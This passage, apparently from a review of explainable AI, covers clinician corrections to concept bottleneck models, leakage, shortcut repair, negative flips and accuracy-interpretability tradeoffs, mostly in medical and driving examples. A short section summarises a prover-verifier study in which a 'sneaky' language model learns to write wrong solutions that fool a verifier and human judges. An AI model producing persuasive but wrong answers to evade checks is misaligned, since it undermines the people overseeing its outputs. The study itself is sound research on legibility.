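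The benefit also depended on training. One way to train both stages together is to minimise a combined error:

total error = error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings

When the researchers set λ to only 0.01, training put little weight on making the first stage's findings match the real ones. Correcting those findings then made the severity predictions slightly less accurate. Training the two stages separately gave the best results when all ten findings were corrected, but slightly worse results when none were.

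### How many corrections, and by whom

In later simulations, how much corrections helped varied widely. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulated correcting every wrong finding in three kinds of scan and measured the change in AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUC rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses.

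*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding a single finding raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the everyday images its model most often got wrong. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose that finding, and a user would not know the answer. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* reports that deleting any one finding from its model, which classifies growths in the bowel, changed the overall performance score by less than one percentage point. A clinician who corrects one finding in such a model may barely change the diagnosis, because the other findings still support it.

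People rarely have time to check a hundred findings per image, so some models select which ones to refer to a person. In an example from *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the model referred only 5 of 112 findings. It is also designed to avoid referring findings that the person is likely to get wrong.

Results with real users are weaker than those from simulations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with dermatology expertise ten skin images each and a model that diagnosed 70 per cent of them correctly. Seven participants made 93 changes to the findings, about half of them to see how the model would respond. The changes generally made the findings more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve, apparently because it weighted the findings differently than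 the participants would have. Participants who changed findings were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two larger experiments with 705 members of the public. In one, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using findings such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. The model classified about eight in ten items correctly.

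| Help given | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and findings | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and findings that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the findings added almost nothing on average. About a third of the people who could change them never did, and even with the sparrows, participants changed only 33 per cent of the wrong findings. They were right about 88 per cent of the sparrows when they changed a finding and 79 per cent when they didn't. However, they chose when to make changes, so the difference may be partly because they found some birds easier than others. There was no such difference with the emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections are most likely to help when the task is hard but the findings are easy to see. A radiologist may be able to determine whether a bone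 spur is present, but "looks abnormal" would be a poor finding to ask about.

### Findings that carry hidden information

A correction can also go wrong because the value for a finding carries information about something else, a problem called leakage. Suppose two patients both have consolidation. The first stage gives 0.95 to the one whose X-ray also shows a breathing tube, and 0.75 to the other. Both values correctly indicate consolidation, but the second stage can learn to treat 0.95 as a sign of a breathing tube and raise its risk estimate accordingly. If a radiologist then changes 0.75 to 1 to confirm the consolidation, the model will raise the second patient's risk as if that patient had a tube too.

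Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A finding leaks information about the diagnosis if:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the model's value for the finding, C is the true finding and Y is the true diagnosis. The model's value should not contain more information about the diagnosis than the true finding does. The model's value for one finding can also leak information about another.

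Leakage often arises because the list of findings is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using findings from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may encode an estimate of spread in its value for the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that estimate as well.

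Developers can prevent leakage by training the two stages separately and passing on only a yes or no for each finding. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that this makes models inaccurate whenever the list of findings is incomplete, as it usually is. For example, the chest X-ray model in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) has 11 findings, all defined by one radiologist, for six diagnoses. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept some leakage as long as developers train the model to give good answers when people correct its findings.

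That training matters because leaky models can become less accurate when people correct their findings. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily with each group of corrected findings in models designed to limit leakage, but dipped partway through in leakier ones. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise found that correcting several findings could increase the error. Even if training solves this problem, a patient contesting a diagnosis would have reason to prefer a model without leakage, because anyone could recompute its output from the findings it displays.

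### Making a correction last

Correcting a finding normally affects only one case, and the model will make the same mistake on the next similar image. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores each correction with the model's internal summary of the image. When a new image is similar enough to a stored one, the system applies the same correction automatically. In a test on altered bird photographs, with simulated corrections, this raised accuracy from 64.8 to 69.1 per cent. Among the images that matched a stored one, accuracy rose from 5.0 to 88.7 per cent. A wrong correction would spread in the same way.

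The memory repairs only the first stage. If the diagnosis is still wrong after someone has corrected every finding, either the second stage is at fault or the list of findings lacks something important. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation: Debugging Medical Imaging Models via Concept Intervention*, retrained the second stage on changed findings. Accuracy rose from 57 to 59 per cent on chest X-rays and from 74.0 to 75.3 per cent on a difficult set of ovarian ultrasound scans, but did not change on an easier set. Their program looked for the fewest changes that would produce the right diagnosis, so the changed findings are not necessarily true.

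### From one case to a class of errors

An error in one case may come from a fault that affects many others. The record of the Tempe crash, for example, showed that Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, which could have affected any object that was hard to identify.

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* shows how researchers can test a fault suggested by an explanation and measure its effect. Heatmaps suggested that a model treated medical instruments in an image as evidence that the bowel was normal. The researchers cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others, and the model's accuracy on abnormal cases fell from 94.3 to 78.3 per cent. A second explanation method had rated instruments as insignificant for the "normal" class, so an engineer would have needed this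 test to know which method to believe.

A hospital could follow the same steps after a successful complaint. It would use the explanation to identify a suspect feature, change that feature in many other images, and measure how often the output changes. If the suspicion is right, it would search its past decisions for patients with the same feature, most of whom will never have complained. Medical experts still have to judge whether the reasoning is wrong because, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out, a model's unusual reasoning can be medically valid but rarely needed.

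### Retraining on a corrected explanation

Once engineers know that a model relies on something irrelevant, they can mark it and retrain. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The first adds a penalty to the error that training tries to minimise. In simplified form:

penalty = λ × Σ A(j) × (∂S/∂x(j))²

A(j) is 1 if a person has marked pixel j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and ∂S/∂x(j) is that pixel's gradient, as in a basic saliency map. If someone marks a hospital tag on an X-ray, a tag pixel with a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.25 × λ to the error, while an unmarked lung pixel with the same gradient adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the model to depend less on the tag.

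The second way is to add copies of the image in which the marked region looks different but the correct answer stays the same. The model then learns that the region does not affect the answer.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a version of the second approach on chest X-rays. They built a program that adds a chosen disease to a real image. Adding a hernia, for example, should not affect a model's score for pneumonia. But in all four existing models they tested, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. They then trained a model on both real and edited images. In internal tests, its AUC was 3 to 19 per cent higher than that of a model trained only on real images. On images from elsewhere, it was 1 to 11 per cent higher for five of six diseases.

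Both approaches can fail. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that penalties often fail when the irrelevant feature is closely correlated with relevant ones that nobody has listed. Edited copies can do harm if an edit accidentally changes the disease itself. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a simulation with otherwise noiseless data in which one such mistake among 1,000 training examples eventually made the model wrong about every case in the worst-affected group. Standard techniques that stop a model from fitting every example exactly reduced this risk.

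### Repairs that cause new errors

The retrained model in the study by Cooke and colleagues learned to underestimate a disease when another was present, because each edited image contained only one added disease. The repair might therefore leave a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure worse off.

Removing one irrelevant feature can also expose the model's dependence on another. Alavi illustrates this with a simple model that adds up the evidence for and against the right answer, and is right when the total is above zero. Suppose the real signs of pneumonia have a strength of 3, a hospital tag 2 and the type of X-ray machine 4. The tag and the machine usually count for the right answer, but sometimes count against it.

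| Patients | Before repair | Tag removed | Machine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features point the right way | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the tag misleads | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the machine misleads | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both mislead | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Before the repair, the model was right about patients for whom only the machine was misleading, because the real signs and the tag together outweighed the machine (3 + 2 − 4 = 1). Removing the model's reliance on the tag makes it wrong about these patients. Removing its reliance on the machine instead makes it right about everyone, since the real signs are stronger than the tag. Engineers should therefore start with the strongest irrelevant feature, which may not be the one that led to the complaint. Alavi proves this pattern only for simple models but also finds it in neural networks trained on images.

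Average accuracy can hide such damage. Suppose the old model was right about 800 of 1,000 patients and the new one is right about 850. The new model might have fixed 90 errors and introduced 40. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the new errors negative flips, and warns that they can include cases about which the model is very confident. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures them as a rate:

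negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

In this example the rate is 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent. To calculate it, the hospital has to keep its old test cases and compare the two models patient by patient. The 40 new errors may share a feature that points to the next fault.

Developers usually test a repair on data without the irrelevant feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that this shows only that the model avoids the known fault, not that it relies on the right evidence. A model that no longer uses the tag might use the patient's age instead. Engineers therefore also need to examine the repaired model's explanations and test any unexpected feature by changing it, as the researchers did with the instruments.

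## Whether better explanations cost performance

A hospital that wants clinicians to catch the pneumonia model's errors could replace the model with a points score that they can recompute by hand. The supplier may object that a readable model would perform worse. The supplier could mean that the new model would be wrong more often, respond more slowly, cost more to build, or expose trade secrets and private data.

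A post hoc explanation cannot reduce a model's accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that the doubt about such explanations is whether they are reliable. The dispute about accuracy concerns explanations that require a different model or different training.

### Speed, money and secrets

Better explanations can add very little time to a decision. Commit2Drive, the driving model that Zhang and colleagues trained to carry out its stated decisions, takes 259.8 milliseconds per planning step, compared with 246.2 for the earlier model MindDrive. A car at 50 km/h travels about 19 centimetres in the extra 13.6 milliseconds. A hospital can avoid delaying an alert by computing the explanation after the alert appears.

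Building a readable model often takes more work. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concedes that it requires experts in the field and harder computations, but argues that when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs this extra work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

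Sometimes a readable rule would be just as accurate, and the only obstacle is the computation needed to find it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives the example of a rule that returns yes if a case meets every condition on any one of three lists. Finding such a rule from data is intractable in general, under a standard assumption in computer science. An efficient program can find an equally accurate rule if it may write the rule as a long series of three-part clauses instead. But with 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 64,000 possible clauses, so the result may be too long for anyone to read.

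Companies keep their models secret more for profit than for performance. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that if a score measures the right thing, people can raise it only by actually improving, for example by becoming more creditworthy. That reply is weaker for models that rely on factors merely correlated with the outcome, because people can change those factors without changing the outcome. Where a secret deserves protection, European law already lets a regulator or court examine it privately.

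### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that models must become less accurate to be more interpretable, an assumption many researchers have made. She also criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but was not based on data.

Rudin's best-known counterexample is a list of three rules that a program learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On the Broward County data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. That shows only that a short list can match one commercial product, which experts designed without standard machine learning. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning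 methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

A short list also reduces the chance of clerical errors, an advantage that tests on clean data don't measure. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent for a form with three entries.

Readable models can also help people improve the data. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms run on the same data differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved performance much more by reading the models and correcting the problems they noticed in the records.

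To explain why accurate simple models might be common, Rudin points to the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many datasets allow a large number of different models that are almost equally accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define this set of models as:

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

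Here L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that the developer will tolerate. If the best model is wrong in 12 per cent of cases and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in 13 per cent of cases or fewer. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a model that people can read.

Without further assumptions, the argument shows only that a large set is more likely to contain a simple model. To prove that the set contains one, Semenova and colleagues have to assume that simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. As an easy first check, they suggest running several standard algorithms on the data. If all perform about equally well, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

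A large set also brings predictive multiplicity, so the hospital's choice among equally accurate models could determine whether this patient gets an alert.

### When restricting the model costs accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues treat interpretability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose, and split a trained model's error into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

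The approximation error is the error of the best model the developer is allowed to choose. The estimation error is the additional error that arises because the developer has limited data and may pick a worse model. Restricting the choice of models cannot reduce the approximation error, because it only removes options. It can reduce the estimation error, because a developer with fewer models to choose from is less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

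Suppose the best flexible model would be wrong about 10 per cent of patients, and the best readable one about 13 per cent.

| | Flexible model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 500 patients | 10 + 8 = 18% wrong | 13 + 2 = 15% wrong |
| Trained on 50,000 patients | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5% wrong | 13 + 0.1 = 13.1% wrong |

Restricting the hospital to readable models improves accuracy with data from 500 patients but reduces it with data from 50,000. If the best readable model were also wrong about only 10 per cent of patients, the restriction would not reduce accuracy however much data the hospital had. A loss of accuracy is therefore common under some conditions but not inevitable.

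Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, narrows the earlier claim to noisy problems, where cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes and extra complexity brings little benefit. In problems without noise, the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate such problems, which include most work on images and language.

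In the invented pneumonia case, a readable model has a good chance of matching an opaque one because predicting pneumonia from a few readings is a noisy problem. But whether a camera image shows a pedestrian has a definite answer, and the invented car would probably miss more people if it used a short list of rules instead of an opaque model.

### Comparisons on tables and images

Most comparisons on tables of data use boosted trees as the opaque model. These are collections of small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. A leading readable alternative is the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to boosted trees.

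Adding up separate effects works less well when inputs interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models lose performance on data dominated by complicated interactions, though they remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. In the invented pneumonia model, a sum of separate effects gave a patient with fever and low oxygen a risk of 0.75 instead of 0.80. One additional term makes it exact:

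risk = 0.10 + 0.20 × fever + 0.30 × low oxygen + 0.20 × both

A clinician can still read this formula. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses the same idea, limiting each tree to two successive splits so it combines at most two inputs. It reports that these models can predict better than the explainable boosting machine.

The measured gaps in accuracy between opaque and readable models are often modest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug research tasks in which the best opaque method was on average less than 5 percentage points more accurate than the main readable one. But a 5-point gap would mean 50 more wrong outputs per 1,000 patients, so a hospital could not dismiss a gap near that size.

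Opaque models have also improved. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, with TabPFN-3, a large neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately on 13 of 14 datasets. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best opaque model, though the gap may be small.

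General rankings are little help in choosing a readable model for the pneumonia alert. Billa and colleagues found a fairly stable order among methods that predict a quantity, but no such order among methods that sort cases into two classes, as the alert does. A hospital would have to test several readable models on its own records. Their comparison did not include opaque models, so the hospital would have to test one of those too.

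Rudin's main example of a readable network for images compares parts of a bird photograph with typical parts of known species. It was about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. Results on birds are weak evidence about X-rays, but Koh and colleagues reported that their concept bottleneck model, which names findings before it gives a diagnosis, graded arthritis on knee X-rays about as accurately as a standard network. That result depends on a good list of findings, since an incomplete one lowers accuracy or causes leakage.

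### The price of consistent reasons in driving

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measured how training a driving model to give better reasons affects its performance. The model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, states a decision and then plans a path. They trained copies of it with different rewards and tested them on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany. Trajectory error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged a response consistent only if its description fitted the scene and each later step fitted what came before.

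| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error | Consistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasons similar to an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and consistent reasons | 4.32 m | 61.4% |
| Reasons from which the path could be predicted | 5.55 m | 25.0% |

Rewarding accurate paths alone gave the lowest error, but more than half of the responses were still inconsistent. Rewarding consistency as well raised the share of consistent responses by 18 percentage points. Foutter and colleagues report that this increased trajectory error by about 5 per cent, though the increases calculated from their tables are 3.7 per cent for Germany and 3.0 per cent for the United States.

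The training in the last row did badly on both accuracy and the quality of its reasons, which suggests that the two don't trade off smoothly. Even the training that ignored reasons made them more consistent than they were at the start.

The effect of a 4 per cent larger error on safety is unclear. A path can differ from the human driver's and be just as safe, and the tests used recordings, so they did not show what would happen if a car followed its planned path. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful. The training signal came from a critic trained on Gemini's judgements, so the final scores may partly reflect agreement with those judgements.

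Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasons to be most useful in rare situations. They tested this by editing hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency responded properly in both its reasons and its path in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.5 per cent) for the model trained only on paths. These counts are too small to support the claim.

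Commit2Drive suggests that better explanations need not reduce performance, at least for the narrower aim of making the plan match the stated decision. In simulated driving, Commit2Drive scored 78.50 out of 100, compared with MindDrive's published score of 78.04 and the 73.24 that MindDrive scored when Zhang and colleagues ran it. Training on examples that showed how each alternative decision would look improved both consistency and performance. When Zhang and colleagues left those examples out, mismatches between decision and plan rose from 2 to 25 per cent of frames, and the driving score fell by 2.9 points.

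### Legible answers from language models

A language model trained only to get answers right may write solutions that people find hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) tried to prevent this with a contest between models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" one learns to write wrong solutions that fool it.

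During training, the helpful model became more accurate, and people with limited time became better at judging its solutions. Legibility therefore did not stop the model from improving, but it may have limited the improvement, because training for correct answers alone could have raised accuracy further. People became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. A clear style is therefore no evidence that an answer is right, and a hospital would need to know what the developer had rewarded.

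*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) imposes a stricter structure by building a decision tree of short yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is coughing up blood, and having a language model answer each one. On five text-sorting tasks with four small language models, its average accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of DSPy, a method that automatically improves the instructions given to a model. A different readable design, in which a language model tagged each text using a fixed list of concepts and a small tree used only the tags, averaged about 15 points below DSPy. People can follow the tree in both designs, so the difference comes from how much useful information each design passes to its tree.

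Neither tree was always the best choice. For recognising tuberculosis from patients' descriptions, simple rules based on word frequencies were right 80.2 per cent of the time, while the tree of questions averaged 72.8 per cent. But a patient could contest the answer to "Are you coughing up blood?" much more easily than a rule that depends on whether the score for "nasal" is below 0.238, which is readable only in a technical sense.

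### Accuracy of the system and accuracy of the decision

A model's accuracy matters less than how many final decisions are correct after people review its outputs. Suppose an opaque pneumonia model is correct for about 9,200 of 10,000 patients and a readable one for about 9,000. Clinicians accept 98 per cent of correct outputs from either model. They catch 25 per cent of the opaque model's errors and, in two alternative scenarios, 60 or 30 per cent of the readable model's.

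| | Opaque model | Readable model, 60% of errors caught | Readable model, 30% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 9,016 | 8,820 | 8,820 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 200 of 800 | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Correct final decisions | 9,216 | 9,420 | 9,120 |

The readable but less accurate model leads to 204 more correct decisions if clinicians catch 60 per cent of its errors, but 96 fewer if they catch 30 per cent. After the switch, clinicians accept 196 fewer correct outputs, so the number of correct decisions rises only if they catch at least 197 more errors than before. Here, that means catching about 40 per cent of the readable model's errors in total.

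A supplier cannot assume that readability will help clinicians catch errors, because the heatmaps and boxes in the chest X-ray experiments did not measurably do so. Those explanations were added to a prediction. A points score that clinicians can recompute might do better, but the hospital would have to test it, including on cases where the score is wrong.

These totals also weight all errors equally and count only the decisions made at the time. A readable model may help patients contest errors that clinicians missed, and help engineers find the cause of those errors. If a repair raised the readable model's accuracy to 92 per cent, that model would match the opaque one even before clinicians reviewed its outputs.

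### When an opaque system is defensible

London's argument that doctors may rely on well-tested treatments they cannot explain is strongest when people could not use an explanation in time. A driver with two seconds left will catch almost none of an automatic braking system's errors, however easy the system is to understand. If an opaque detector misses fewer pedestrians than an understandable one in tests that include unlit roads, the manufacturer should use the opaque one and put its effort into recording what it detected so that engineers can repair it.

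The supplier of the pneumonia alert should first have to show that its opaque model really is more accurate than an interpretable one. Rudin proposes that organisations selling opaque models should report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter version would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The reporting rule is easier to enforce, but a supplier could satisfy it while making little effort to build a good interpretable model. Someone without a stake in the result should therefore run the comparison, using patients from the hospital that will use the model. The hospital can then ask whether clinicians also make better decisions with the opaque model, and whether its advantage holds for each major group of patients.

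Better testing can justify using an opaque model even if it is no more accurate than the alternative. A points score that nobody has tested on a hospital's own patients may look reasonable but be wrong, while years of results from an opaque model show how often it fails. This is a reason to use the opaque model only until there is equally good evidence about the points score.

When a lender decides on loans without human involvement, European law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. The applicant has that right even if the lender's opaque model is more accurate than one it could explain. If the lender cannot extract a faithful explanation from the opaque model, it should use one it can explain, even if that means a few more bad loans.
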